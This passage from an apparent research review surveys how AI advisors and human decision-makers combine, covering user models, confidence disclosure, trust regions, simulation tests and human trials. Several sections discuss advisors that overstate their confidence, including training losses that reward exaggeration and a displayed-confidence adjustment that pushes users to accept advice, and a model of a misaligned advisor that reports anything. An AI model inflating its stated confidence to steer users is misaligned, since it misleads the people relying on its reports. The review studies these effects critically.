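The same recommendation can mean different things when different advisors make it. Suppose half of all applicants are good. One algorithm recommends hiring 90% of applicants, including every good one, so about 56% of those it recommends are good. Another recommends 40% of applicants, and 90% of those are good. A manager who wants to be at least 70% sure would sensibly ignore a recommendation to hire from the first algorithm and follow one from the second, even for the same applicant.

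McLaughlin and Spiess write each potential decision as a function of the entire recommendation rule as well as the recommendation itself. In the model of Ma and colleagues, the response can depend on the recommendation and the situation, but not on what the advisor recommends in other situations. McLaughlin and Spiess note that behavior could in principle change arbitrarily from one rule to the next, so they require their assumptions to hold under every candidate rule. The value of κ must therefore be valid for every candidate advisor, not just one.

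People may also differ in how much they infer from what an advisor chooses to show them. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study algorithms that show a person a few features of a case instead of a recommendation. A sophisticated user considers why the algorithm chose those features, while a naive user considers only the features' values. For instance, an algorithm could show one irrelevant entry from a patient's file whenever the patient is ill and another whenever the patient is healthy. A doctor who knows this code gets every diagnosis right, but the entries are useless to one who doesn't.

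Guo and Spiess prove that the best policy for sophisticated users can be arbitrarily worse for naive users than a policy designed for naive users. Designing for naive users can also forgo an arbitrarily large benefit for sophisticated ones. But sophisticated users never do worse than naive ones under the same policy, so the best policy for naive users is also the max-min choice, the one with the best worst-case result. If the number of features the algorithm may show is fixed, finding this policy takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best policy for sophisticated users is NP-hard. The main model assumes that both kinds of user know the true distribution of the features, which real users may not.

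### Saying nothing

Showing people fewer features can help them. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, Guo and Spiess found that showing ten features chosen for each home led to a lower loss than showing all 43 features other than the price. A simulated user who sees a feature also revises their beliefs about the hidden ones, so a true but unrepresentative fact sometimes misleads them more than it informs them.

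In the two-advisor example, advisor 2's weakness was that users might accept its 50% advice, which is worthless. If the advisor gives no advice on those cases and users solve them themselves, the average stays at 0.65 regardless of how willing users are to accept low-confidence advice.

| Real user | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | Advisor 2, silent at low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
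| Accepts all advice | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Accepts half of the high-confidence advice and nothing else | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Right 80% of the time and knows it | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Right 80% of the time but believes they never err | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Accepts advice exactly when it is wrong | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.425 |

Silence never lowers advisor 2's value in this table, and it removes the trade-off between doing well with the assumed user and doing well with one who accepts everything. It does not help when users accept too little advice or when the model is wrong about their skill.

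The result also depends on users solving the cases where the advisor is silent. If they guess on a share g of those cases, each guess is worth 0 instead of 0.50, and the average falls to 0.65 − 0.25g, the same loss that over-acceptance caused before. A developer who withholds advice therefore no longer needs to know how people respond to weak advice, but does need to know how they respond to silence. People may be less likely to guess when they see no suggestion, but a radiologist could also take silence to mean that the scan is clear.

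The developer must still decide when the advisor should be silent, and the right choice depends on the user's skill. If advisor 1 withheld all its 74% advice, a user who never errs would gain slightly (from 0.48 to 0.50 if they accept everything). A user who is right 80% of the time and knows it would drop from 0.48 to 0.10.

Silence may also affect how people treat the remaining advice. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Noti and Chen, who found that people rely more on an advisor that sometimes withholds its help. That would benefit advisor 2, whose remaining advice is 90% accurate.

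### Measuring accuracy instead of modeling behavior

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) replaces the user model with a single measured curve. An AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, and the designer can let the AI classify the statement or pass it to a person with some message about the estimate. The curve, H(x), is the probability that the person classifies the statement correctly after a message implying that it is true with probability x. Mistrust, laziness and bad arithmetic all affect H, but the designer doesn't need to separate their effects.

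The method assumes that people's accuracy depends on the message only through x. They must do equally well whether they are told that the estimate is 70% or that it is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, and the wording must not matter. People may reason badly, or try less hard when the AI is confident, as long as those reactions also depend only on x.

The assumption usually fails if the person and the AI share evidence. Suppose they have exactly the same information. A person told that the AI's estimate is 50% can only guess whether the statement is true, and is right half the time. A person told that the estimate is either 0% or 100%, with equal chances, can tell which from their own evidence, and is always right. Yet x is the same for both messages. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between human and AI estimates was low, at 0.200 for false statements and 0.133 for true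 ones.

The designer can calculate the best policy from H and the distribution of the AI's estimates. A message can replace several estimates with their average but can't make them more extreme. If H is convex (curves upwards), this averaging never helps, so the designer should disclose the exact estimate whenever a person decides. The AI should decide alone wherever H(x) < max(x, 1 − x), because it is more accurate than the person there.

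Blurring can help if the curve is not convex. Agarwal and colleagues allow H to measure other goals, including effort, if the designer can observe them. Suppose a cautious user never errs when solving, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 as before, but accepts advice only when the stated confidence is at least 90%. Half of the advisor's recommendations are 85% likely to be right and half are 95% likely. If the advisor states these figures, the user solves the first group and gets 0.50, and accepts the second and gets 0.90, for an average of 0.70. If the advisor always states 90%, which is true on average, the user accepts everything and gets 0.80. The developer can find this improvement by measuring results at each confidence level, without knowing why the user is cautious.

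The method needs only records of how accurately people decide when they see the AI's exact estimates. If the assumption holds, the resulting policy is the best possible combination of automation and disclosure. In a fact-checking experiment, the method's predictions for five policies were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Agarwal and colleagues also show that the same policy can still be best under a weaker assumption, which allows accuracy to depend on the whole range of estimates consistent with a message. If the corresponding curve remains convex, the designer should still disclose every estimate that goes to a person.

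This approach can also address the problem that people's behavior depends on the whole advisor. In the hiring example, a "hire" recommendation from one algorithm implied a 56% chance that the applicant was good, while the same recommendation from the other implied 90%. If people understand this difference, the designer can read both results off the same curve.

Agarwal and colleagues use this property to predict what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o, the model in their experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. Without testing any more people, they estimate that the best collaboration would be negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate holds only if people perform equally well at a given x with either model. They might not, because statements that a much stronger model is unsure about may also be harder for people to check.

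### Predicting responses for many objectives

Omniprediction trains one predictor to serve many objectives without retraining. For example, a hospital may want to consult its specialists freely on a quiet morning and sparingly on a busy night. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) extends omniprediction to people whose answers depend on how a system presents its advice.

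For each case, their system chooses an action, which specifies whether to consult a person, how to present the AI's prediction (for example, with a warning or an altered confidence score), and how to combine the person's answer with that prediction. A model predicts the probability of each possible outcome for every case and action, where an outcome consists of the final answer and the correct answer. Once the developer supplies a measure of error and a penalty for using human time, the system can calculate each action's expected loss and favor the actions with the lowest expected loss.

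The outcome model doesn't have to be right about every case. Gao and colleagues require only that its predicted average loss be within ε of the true average loss for two groups of policies: those in a chosen comparison class, and those that the system would derive from the model itself. This must hold for every objective the developer might supply. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely.
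2. An auditing procedure searches records of past collaboration for a policy and an objective on which the predicted and actual losses differ too much. It reweights the records to reflect how often the policy would take each action.
3. If the true loss is higher than predicted, an update makes high-loss outcomes more likely under the actions that the policy favors. If it is lower, the update does the reverse.
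4. The procedure repeats with fresh records until the audit finds no gap larger than ε.

The final policy's expected loss is then at most

2ε + log(number of actions)/τ

above that of the best policy in the comparison class. The proof resembles that of the 2Bε bound for a single decision. One ε covers the error in the chosen policy's predicted loss, and the other covers the error for the best comparison policy. The last term arises because the system chooses actions partly at random, and a higher τ makes it favor the best-looking action more strongly. With 12 actions, ε = 0.05 and τ = 50, the bound is 0.15 on top of the best policy's loss. Raising τ shrinks the last term but increases the number of records that the audit needs.

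In every kind of case, the records must cover each action with probability at least γ. The number of records sufficient for an audit grows with 1/(γ²ε²), so halving γ can quadruple it. Gao and colleagues also prove that the number of records any method of this kind needs grows at least as fast as 1/(γε²). Ordinary hospital records will rarely qualify, because a hospital that always displays advice in the same way has no data on the alternatives.

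Gao and colleagues do not assume a particular formula for how people respond, but they do assume that the mix of cases and the responses to a given action in a given case stay the same after deployment. McLaughlin and Spiess's objection applies here. Suppose a warning appeared on a random half of the cases in the records, and the new policy shows it on only 5%. Doctors may take the warning more seriously when it is rare, and the records can't show how much more.

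The method did well on recorded assessments of chest X-rays by 159 radiologists. When using human time carried no penalty, the policy scored 0.025 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than the best of the fixed approaches, such as always showing radiologists the AI's prediction. As the penalty rose, the same model shifted towards using the AI alone. Two other tests used simulated responses, and Gao and colleagues caution that those results depend on how accurate the simulators are.

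### Prediction sets that adapt to changing behavior

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows people's behavior to change in any way. For example, a doctor lists the diagnoses they consider plausible, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The final set should be small but contain the correct diagnosis. The developer chooses two error rates: ε, how often the AI may remove a correct diagnosis that the doctor listed, and δ, how often it may fail to add a correct one that the doctor missed.

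Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets meeting these targets include each diagnosis whose score, 1 minus its probability, is below a threshold. One threshold applies to the diagnoses on the doctor's list, and another applies to the rest. In practice, the AI's estimates replace the true probabilities. If past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the developer can set both thresholds from past cases and guarantee the two error rates.

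Exchangeability fails if the doctor changes habits after working with the AI, perhaps by listing fewer diagnoses because they expect the AI to add the missing ones. The online version therefore adjusts the thresholds after every case. If the doctor listed the correct diagnosis, only the threshold for listed diagnoses changes. It rises by η(1 − ε) if the AI removed the correct diagnosis and falls by ηε if the AI kept it, where η sets the speed of adjustment. With ε and η both at 0.05, one error raises the threshold by 0.0475, and 19 successes cancel that increase. The threshold for unlisted diagnoses follows the same rule, with δ in place of ε.

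This guarantees the error rates because scores lie between 0 and 1. When the threshold is above 1, the AI keeps every listed diagnosis and the threshold can only fall; when it is below 0, the AI removes them all and the threshold can only rise. The threshold therefore stays within a limited range. Its net change equals η times the number of errors in excess of the target, so that excess is also bounded, whatever the doctor does. After 1,000 cases in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis, the actual error rate must be within about 2.1 percentage points of the 5% target. After 100 cases the margin is 21 points, so the guarantee is weak.

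Noorani and colleagues tested the method on noisy images, using recorded human labels to build the initial sets. When they switched from two-label to three-label sets, the online method stayed close to its targets, while fixed thresholds drifted away. They programmed this switch; it was not a response by people working with the AI.

The guarantee requires no assumptions about people, but someone must find out the correct answer after every case. It does not limit the size of the sets or cover what the doctor does with them. For example, a set containing every known disease would always include the right one but would be useless to the doctor. The method therefore controls the quality of the advice but does not guarantee team utility.

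### Users who discount extreme reports

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study the problem from the user's side. Their advisor truthfully reports its belief with a known probability α. Otherwise, it is misaligned and may report anything. The user wants a rule for acting on the advisor's reports that gives the best guaranteed payoff, so the user plans for the most harmful reports a misaligned advisor could make.

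The best rule has a trust region. The user takes reports inside the region at face value and combines them with their own information as usual. They treat a report outside the region as if it were the boundary point that would serve them best if the report were true. The trust region limits how far any report can move the user, because a misaligned advisor can do more damage when the user reacts more strongly to extreme reports.

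Dworczak and Smolin work out the region for a doctor deciding whether to order more tests. The doctor has a private signal, the AI has a separate one, each signal is equally likely to imply any probability of illness, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. For α above one half, the trust region runs from L to 1 − L, where

L = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α)

| Probability that the AI is aligned (α) | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
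| --- | --- |
| 0.50 or less | None |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% |
| 0.90 | 24% to 76% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% |

Even a doctor who is 99% sure that the AI is aligned should therefore treat a report of 99.9% as 92%. The limits depend on the decision. If missing an illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the region shifts upwards and the doctor trusts high reports more. If the user has only two options and no information of their own, the best rule is generally to trust every report or none. With more than two possible states, such as several competing diagnoses, advice can be worth using even when α is well below one half.

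Bansal and colleagues' loss rewards overstated confidence, but with clipping, exaggeration by an advisor trained on it may bring no real benefit. A doctor with α = 0.90 treats reports of 80% and 100% alike as 76%, so exaggerating from 80% to 100% raises the training score without changing the decision. Clipping does not protect the doctor from exaggeration inside the trust region, such as a report of 75% when the true probability is 60%.

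Exaggeration can also make honest reports less useful. In the model, an advisor is aligned only if it reports its true belief, so one that routinely overstates its confidence is misaligned even if it means no harm. If doctors notice the exaggeration and lower α from 0.95 to 0.90, the upper limit of the trust region falls from 83% to 76%. A truthful report of 83% then has less effect than before.

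Dworczak and Smolin describe what a cautious user should do, but real users may discount confident advice for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. Therefore, a developer who sees users resist confident advice can't conclude that they doubt the advisor's honesty. If users do doubt its honesty, higher stated confidence won't persuade them, because every report beyond the boundary has the same effect.

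## Simulation tests that pair an advisor with a different user

The direct way to measure how much a wrong user model hurts team performance is to train an advisor for one kind of user and then pair it with another. Bansal and colleagues did not run that test, but their published results are detailed enough to calculate how one very different user would have fared. The results also show that team training can lower team performance even when the user behaves exactly as assumed.

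### When the user behaves as assumed

Bansal and colleagues trained linear classifiers and small neural networks on six yes-or-no tasks, once with log-loss and once with their team loss. Two tasks (Moons and Scenario1) were synthetic, and the other four used real data on German loans, American credit risk (FICO), reoffending, and deaths in hospital (MIMIC). They simulated a user who never erred and set λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the acceptance threshold was 0.75.

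Team training raised expected utility, the score it maximizes, in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But it lowered empirical utility, the reward earned under the payoff table, in nine of the 12, including all eight on real data.

The reason is that the team loss undervalues good advice when the advisor's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the advisor states confidence p on a group of accepted cases and is right on a share r of them, then with β = 1 the user's average reward is 2r − 1, but the average expected utility is (2r − 1)(2p − 1). An advisor that states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time therefore gives the user an average reward of 0.6 per case but scores only 0.36. Leaving those cases to the user scores 0.5, so the loss favors making the advisor less confident, even though the team then loses 0.1 per case. For a calibrated advisor, this conflict arises at any confidence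 between 75% and about 85%.

The other way to raise the score is to overstate confidence, but this did not work on FICO. The ordinary linear advisor was 72.9% accurate, so it would score only 0.458 with full confidence in every answer. Training instead produced an advisor that was always unsure. This raised expected utility from 0.487 to 0.500 but lowered empirical utility from 0.575 to 0.500, which is what the user earns alone. In actual rewards, the team was therefore 0.075 better off with the ordinary advisor than the user was alone, although Bansal and colleagues took the 0.487 to mean that this advisor left the team worse off than an unaided person.

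A better optimizer would not have solved the problem. Bansal and colleagues reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier, so the search could not get stuck on a worse one. Expected utility rose on all six tasks, but empirical utility still fell on five.

### A user who accepts everything

With β = 1, a user who accepts every recommendation earns 2 × accuracy − 1 on average. Bansal and colleagues did not include this user, so the last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies they report for the linear classifiers. The other columns show the paper's empirical utilities.

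| Task | Assumed user, ordinary advisor | Assumed user, team-optimized advisor | Accepts everything, ordinary advisor | Accepts everything, team-optimized advisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO | 0.575 | 0.500 | 0.458 | −0.036 |
| German loans | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.508 | 0.478 |
| MIMIC | 0.800 | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.754 |
| Moons | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.770 | 0.730 |
| Reoffending | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.338 | −0.002 |
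| Scenario1 | 0.593 | 0.654 | 0.716 | 0.386 |

The damage depends on how much training lowered the advisor's accuracy on cases the assumed user was expected to solve. On FICO, accuracy on these cases fell from 72.9% to 48.2%. The assumed user ignores all of this advice, so the drop does them no harm, but a user who follows it would do only about as well as chance. On MIMIC, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so a user who accepts all the advice is barely affected.

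Scenario1 is the only linear task on which team training helped the assumed user. The gain is 0.061 with that user and the loss is 0.330 with a user who accepts all advice, so the ordinary advisor is better on average once about 16% of users accept all advice. The break-even point is the same if every user instead accepts a random 16% of the low-confidence advice.

In the Scenario1 row, the user who accepts everything from the ordinary advisor earns more (0.716) than the assumed user, who is supposedly rational (0.593). If the advisor were calibrated, a rational user would do at least as well as any other, so the advisor must have been right more often than its stated confidence implied. Correcting that confidence would have earned the assumed user at least 0.716, more than team training achieved. The same is true of the two neural-network comparisons in which team training raised empirical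 utility. In both, the ordinary advisor was right practically every time, but its stated confidence was sometimes too low for the user to accept its advice. Recalibrating the ordinary advisor could therefore have beaten every real gain from team training in these experiments.

Bansal and colleagues also varied the user's accuracy and found larger gains in expected utility for less accurate users. But they retrained the advisor for each user, so the user model was never wrong. On FICO, retraining for a user who is right 80% of the time gave an expected utility of 0.39, compared with 0.257 for the ordinary advisor. If they had kept the advisor trained for a perfect user, and its confidence had stayed below the 0.55 at which the 80%-accurate user accepts advice, that user would have solved every case alone, with an expected utility of 0.10.

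### Noisier users

Wolczynski and colleagues ran a mismatch test on heart-disease diagnosis. When a recommendation contradicts the simulated doctor's first answer, the doctor combines their own confidence with the advisor's to estimate how likely the advisor is to be right. The probability that the doctor accepts the recommendation rises steeply with that estimate. With the parameters the researchers chose, it is about 18% at an estimate of 34%, 82% at 66%, and 96% at 80%.

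The developer did not know this rule and fitted an acceptance model to simulated interactions. The model predicted acceptance well, with an AUC above 0.9. (The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher acceptance probability to a recommendation the doctor accepts than to one the doctor rejects, so random guessing would score 0.5.) Wolczynski and colleagues trained an advisor with this model, then kept the advisor fixed and paired it with a series of doctors whose acceptance decisions contained more and more random noise.

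The advisor's added value shrank as the noise increased. Added value is the improvement over the doctor alone, minus a penalty for dealing with contradictions. When that penalty was large, the added value sometimes became negative.

When the penalty α for contradicting the doctor is large, overestimating how often the doctor will accept can turn an expected net gain into a net loss. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and the advisor is 80% likely to be right when it contradicts the doctor. Each accepted contradiction cuts the expected loss by 0.6, but each contradiction adds α whether or not the doctor accepts it. If the developer expects 90% acceptance and gets 70%, the net gain per contradiction drops from 0.44 to 0.32 at α = 0.1, and from 0.04 to −0.08 at α = 0.5.

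Wolczynski and colleagues propose that, before deployment, the developer test the advisor with the doctor on risk-free validation cases, and not use it if the team does worse than the doctor alone. In the simulations, this check blocked the harmful advisors. In most settings it made no difference, partly because the advisor already withheld advice it predicted would not help.

The check has an advantage over a better acceptance model because it measures results. It can detect a doctor who accepts too much advice as well as one who accepts it at random, and the developer doesn't need to know why the doctor does so. The developer could also run an ordinary advisor on the same cases and keep whichever advisor does better.

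The check is limited by its small number of cases. The heart-disease dataset has 87 validation cases, and a real doctor can see each one fresh only once. Suppose the advisor changes 12 of the doctor's decisions, eight for the better and four for the worse. An advisor whose changes are no better than coin flips would do at least this well about 19% of the time. The check also can't detect changes after deployment, such as a doctor who slowly stops reading the scans.

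The same researchers also tested a systematic error, although they present it as a comparison between training methods. They trained an advisor as if the doctor would accept all advice, then paired it with doctors who rejected some. One simulated doctor was 90% accurate on men and 60% accurate on women, but 97.5% confident about everyone. This advisor's advice about women was accurate but not confident enough to convince the doctor, who often rejected it. The advisor trained with the fitted acceptance model contradicted the doctor less often and with more confidence. Although most of the patients were men, 65% of its contradictions were about women, and it added more value. Across the wider set of simulations, the advisor that assumed full acceptance sometimes left the team worse off than the doctor alone.

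In the noise test, some of the lost value may come from the doctor's erratic behavior rather than the wrong user model. An erratic doctor makes poorer use of any advice, even from an advisor trained for erratic doctors. Isolating the loss caused by the wrong model would require comparing the fixed advisor with one retrained for each new doctor.

### Wrong models of motivation

*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a study of health coaching, includes a benchmark of this kind. The paper covers goals such as recovering from a shoulder injury, which take long effort with little immediate reward. The AI system chooses when to intervene rather than recommending a decision. It can make the future feel closer, for example with a guided exercise in imagining it, or make the effort feel lighter, for example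 with a badge. The patient then decides whether to exercise.

Their user model is a chain of states leading to the goal. At each state, the patient weighs the burden of exercising against a discounted reward at the end. Suppose the goal is worth 10, each session costs 1 and always moves the patient one state forward, and quitting is worth 0. A patient k sessions away who discounts by γ values carrying on at

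10γ^k − (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.5, this value is 1 when the goal is two sessions away and −0.5 when it is three away, so the patient exercises only within two sessions of the goal. If an intervention raises γ to 0.6, the value at three sessions becomes 0.2 and the patient exercises, but the value at four is still negative. The system should therefore intervene only at three sessions, because the patient exercises without help at two or fewer and would not exercise even with the intervention at four or more.

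Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy always has this shape when the chain model is correct. They also prove a more useful converse, that if the best policy for some more complicated person has the same shape, then some version of the chain leads to exactly the same policy. For example, an intervention might backfire and make a patient less willing to exercise. A chain in which interventions have no effect describes this patient wrongly, but it still leads to the right policy, which is to do nothing.

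They ran 12 robustness tests for errors outside this class, each at a low and a high level of error, with 200 simulated people per test. In nine of the tests, one parameter of the chain fluctuated randomly at every step. In another, people sometimes chose the worse action. In the last two, the person moved on a two-dimensional grid that no chain could represent, so the chain could correctly track either the distance to the goal or the distance to quitting, but not both. The system learned the chain's parameters as it went along. The table shows average rewards in the sixth episode for half of the tests, alongside those of the best of five simpler methods.

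| Error in the user model | Low error: chain | Low error: best alternative | High error: chain | High error: best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the goal fluctuates | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor fluctuates | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Burden fluctuates | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Person sometimes picks the worse action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
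| Wrong distance to quitting | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Wrong distance to the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

At the low level, the chain model had the best average in 10 of the 12 tests (nine according to the paper's text). At the high level, it had the best average in seven and trailed in the others by less than the margin of error, except when the distance to the goal was wrong.

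The low reward in the two worst rows has different causes. When the burden fluctuated, even an ideal policy with knowledge of the person did badly, so the low reward mostly reflects people who are hard to help. When the chain had the wrong distance to the goal, simpler methods did much better, so the user model caused the low reward. This error was in the model's structure rather than noise, and it clearly reduced reward even at the low level. Chan, Critch and Dragan found a similar pattern in reward inference, where assuming the wrong type of bias was often worse than assuming the wrong strength.

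Nofshin and colleagues introduced only one error at a time. They also assumed that people neither learn nor get used to the interventions, though they note that habituation is well documented in digital health.

### Uncertain confidence thresholds

Amin and colleagues tested their trust model on WoofNette, a set of images of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. Their simulated users make mistakes at rates taken from 4,644 human answers and are right 65.1% of the time. The simulation draws a new confidence threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 for every decision. As before, unsure users follow an advisor more often if it agrees with them on decisions where they are confident.

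A single advisor has to agree with users on some cases and be accurate on others, so Amin and colleagues also built an adaptive ensemble of two specialists. They trained one to agree with users where users are likely to be confident, and the other to be accurate where users are likely to be unsure. The system shows the answer of whichever specialist is more confident. Team accuracy rose to 75.1% with the ensemble.

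The advisors' own accuracies show what a user who accepts everything would get:

| Advisor | Assumed users | Accepts everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| Single team-optimized advisor | 70.9% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive ensemble | 75.1% | 82.6% |

The single team-optimized advisor has the same weakness as the advisors of Bansal and colleagues. Compared with the ordinary advisor, it gains 1.8 points with the assumed users and loses 4.9 with users who accept everything, so the ordinary advisor is better on average once about 27% of users accept everything. The ensemble does best with both kinds of user, but it has two networks instead of one. Amin and colleagues also stopped training early, at about human accuracy, so that the human could still contribute. A fully trained ordinary advisor might have closed much of the gap.

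The ensemble could still fail users who are more open to correction than the model assumes. Suppose users are wrong on 10% of their confident cases and would accept a contradiction 30% of the time. An advisor that caught all these mistakes would correct 3% of the confident cases, while a specialist trained to agree with confident users would correct almost none.

In a separate simulation of college admissions, Amin and colleagues varied how reliably the system knew which applicants the evaluators felt confident about. The ensemble's advantage shrank steadily as this information got worse, but was still substantial when the information was moderately reliable. Their formula for this decline assumes that sending every case to the wrong specialist would reduce performance by no more than the ensemble improves it. If instead the ensemble gains 4 points and sending every case to the wrong specialist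 would lose 20, misdirecting a fifth of the cases cancels the gain.

### Errors the tests leave out

Most of these tests add random noise to the user's behavior, which is easy to generate but is often the least harmful kind of error. An advisor's value in a single decision is linear in the probability that the user accepts the advice, so errors in opposite directions cancel out unless they are related to the quality of the advice.

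Suppose the developer of advisor 2 from the earlier example expects users to accept 20% of its low-confidence advice, which gives a value of 0.60. If users actually accept 40% of it on half of those cases and none on the other half, the value is still 0.60. If they accept 40% on all of them, the value falls to 0.55, even though the developer's prediction is off by 20 points on every low-confidence case in both situations. Similarly, if a patient's adherence fluctuates independently from one step to the next, the average return is the same as if it stayed at its mean, whereas the numerical studies of adherence found real losses when planners got the mean wrong.

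Noise does some harm when the acceptance rate is near 0% or 100%. A doctor who already accepts a recommendation 96% of the time can't become much more likely to accept it, so random changes mostly lower the rate. This probably explains part of the decline Wolczynski and colleagues observed, because their advisor had chosen advice the doctor would find convincing.

An acceptance model can also have a high AUC despite systematic errors, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance that a doctor accepts confident advice and a 20% chance for other advice, while the doctor actually accepts all of the confident advice and none of the rest. The AUC is 1, the maximum, even though every predicted probability is wrong.

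Researchers who test a systematic error usually test under-acceptance, where users accept less advice than the advisor was trained to expect. Examples include the advisor that assumed full acceptance and most of the numerical work on adherence. In a single decision, under-acceptance mainly moves the team's performance back towards what the person would achieve alone. Over-acceptance exposes the user to the cases on which training gave up accuracy, and it reverses the ranking on Scenario1 and WoofNette. Wolczynski and colleagues, Nofshin and colleagues, and Amin and colleagues never paired an advisor with users who systematically accept more advice than it was trained to expect.

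Tests in which users react unexpectedly to the advisor are also rare. Wolczynski and colleagues simulate a doctor who follows the same acceptance rule with every advisor. Amin and colleagues let trust depend on the advisor, but their test users follow the same trust rule used in training.

A small change to that rule can change which advisor is better. Suppose one advisor agrees with users on 95% of their confident cases and would improve accuracy by 10 points on the others if users always followed it. A second agrees on 70% and would improve accuracy by 14 points. Under the assumed rule, the gains are 9.5 and 9.8 points, so the developer picks the second. If trust is instead proportional to the square of agreement, the gains are 9.0 and 6.9 points, and the first advisor was the better choice. The developer would not have found this error by adding any amount of random noise around the assumed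 rule.

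## Experiments with human participants

Simulated users do what researchers program them to do, so tests with them can't show how far real people depart from a user model. Trials with people can show this, but most measure the overall gain from a new advisor rather than the loss caused by errors in its user model.

### Overstating the advisor's confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their two-stage user model to data from 246 people in the United States. Each person answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: matching paintings to art periods, recognizing cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, or guessing incomes from census data. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which the researchers used in place of an AI's output. It was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time.

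On about half the questions, people moved the pointer after seeing the advice. For people outside the training data, the activation network predicted whether they would move the pointer with an AUC above 0.81. The integration network explained 73% of the variation in how far they moved it.

The researchers then held this user model fixed and searched for the best way to display the advisor's confidence. If A is the log-odds of the original confidence (zero at 50%), the display shows

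1 / (1 + e^(−(αA + β)))

where α and β are at least zero. The recommendation itself never changes. With β = 1, a recommendation no better than a coin flip appears as 73% sure. The search settled on a large β, so even the weakest advice looked fairly confident.

To test the adjustment, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new American participants for each task and showed each person either the original or the adjusted confidence, chosen at random. The adjusted version improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. They then tried the adjustment, without refitting it, on 100 people in the United Kingdom who did the paintings or cities task. The table compares the UK results with the simulated predictions. A person's confidence in the right answer runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when they pick the wrong answer.

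| | Accuracy of advice | Change in final accuracy | Change in confidence in the right answer | Change in how often people move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | 79% | +1.9 points | +0.114 | +9.1 points |
| Simulated | 85% | +3.1 points | +0.131 | +11.1 points |
| UK, paintings | 90% | +8.5 points | +0.150 | +10.1 points |
| UK, cities | 87% | +1.7 points | +0.140 | +16.9 points |
| UK, both tasks | 89% | +5.2 points | +0.149 | +14.3 points |

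The overall UK gain of 5.2 points is larger than the simulation would suggest, but the comparison is imprecise. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of 50 has a standard error of 2 points. The user model was worse at predicting how often people would move. In the American trial, the rate rose by only 3.3 points on average, whereas the model had predicted 9.1. Accuracy still improved because most of the advice was good and the adjustment pushed people towards it.

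The benefit may not depend much on this user model. In a follow-up with 100 Americans on the paintings task, Vodrahalli and colleagues tried displaying the same confidence for every recommendation, which requires no fitting. After they adjusted for people's initial answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original display, 28.5 with the optimized one, and 29.1 with a constant high confidence. With about 25 people per version, the last two results are indistinguishable.

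A constant display doesn't show which recommendations are likely to be wrong, which matters little when 90% are right but more when the advisor makes many mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave each of 110 people one of five advisors. Four were 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. With these four, people's accuracy after advice ranged from 67% to 78% and was higher when the advisor's confidence was more informative. The fifth advisor was only 55% accurate, but its confidence was informative enough that its users also reached 78%. The groups had only 21 to 23 people each, but the result supports Bansal and colleagues' claim that the most accurate advisor isn't always the best teammate.

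The transfer from American to British participants shows that the adjustment works for new but similar people on the same tasks. Both groups were online workers, and neither included experts such as clinicians. The study treated each person's behavior as fixed, so it can't show what happens when people use an overconfident advisor for months and notice its mistakes. During the initial data collection, people didn't learn which of their answers were right.

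The advice was also generally more accurate than the people receiving it. In the simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points with 85%-accurate advice to 0.7 with 75%-accurate advice. If the trend between 79% and 75% continued, the gain would disappear at about 73%, which is still above the 69% accuracy of these people on their own. Overstating an advisor's confidence would probably do harm if the advisor were less accurate than its user.

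Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the adjustment can mislead users, but say they are not proposing it for practical use. Their aim is to show why designers should model how people respond to advice. They also suggest seeing the adjustment as a nudge, because people may not intuitively grasp how much weight a confidence of 70% deserves. This defense works for people who underuse advice, but the adjustment would lead someone who already takes stated confidence at face value to trust the advisor too much.

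### Four user models for one hiring task

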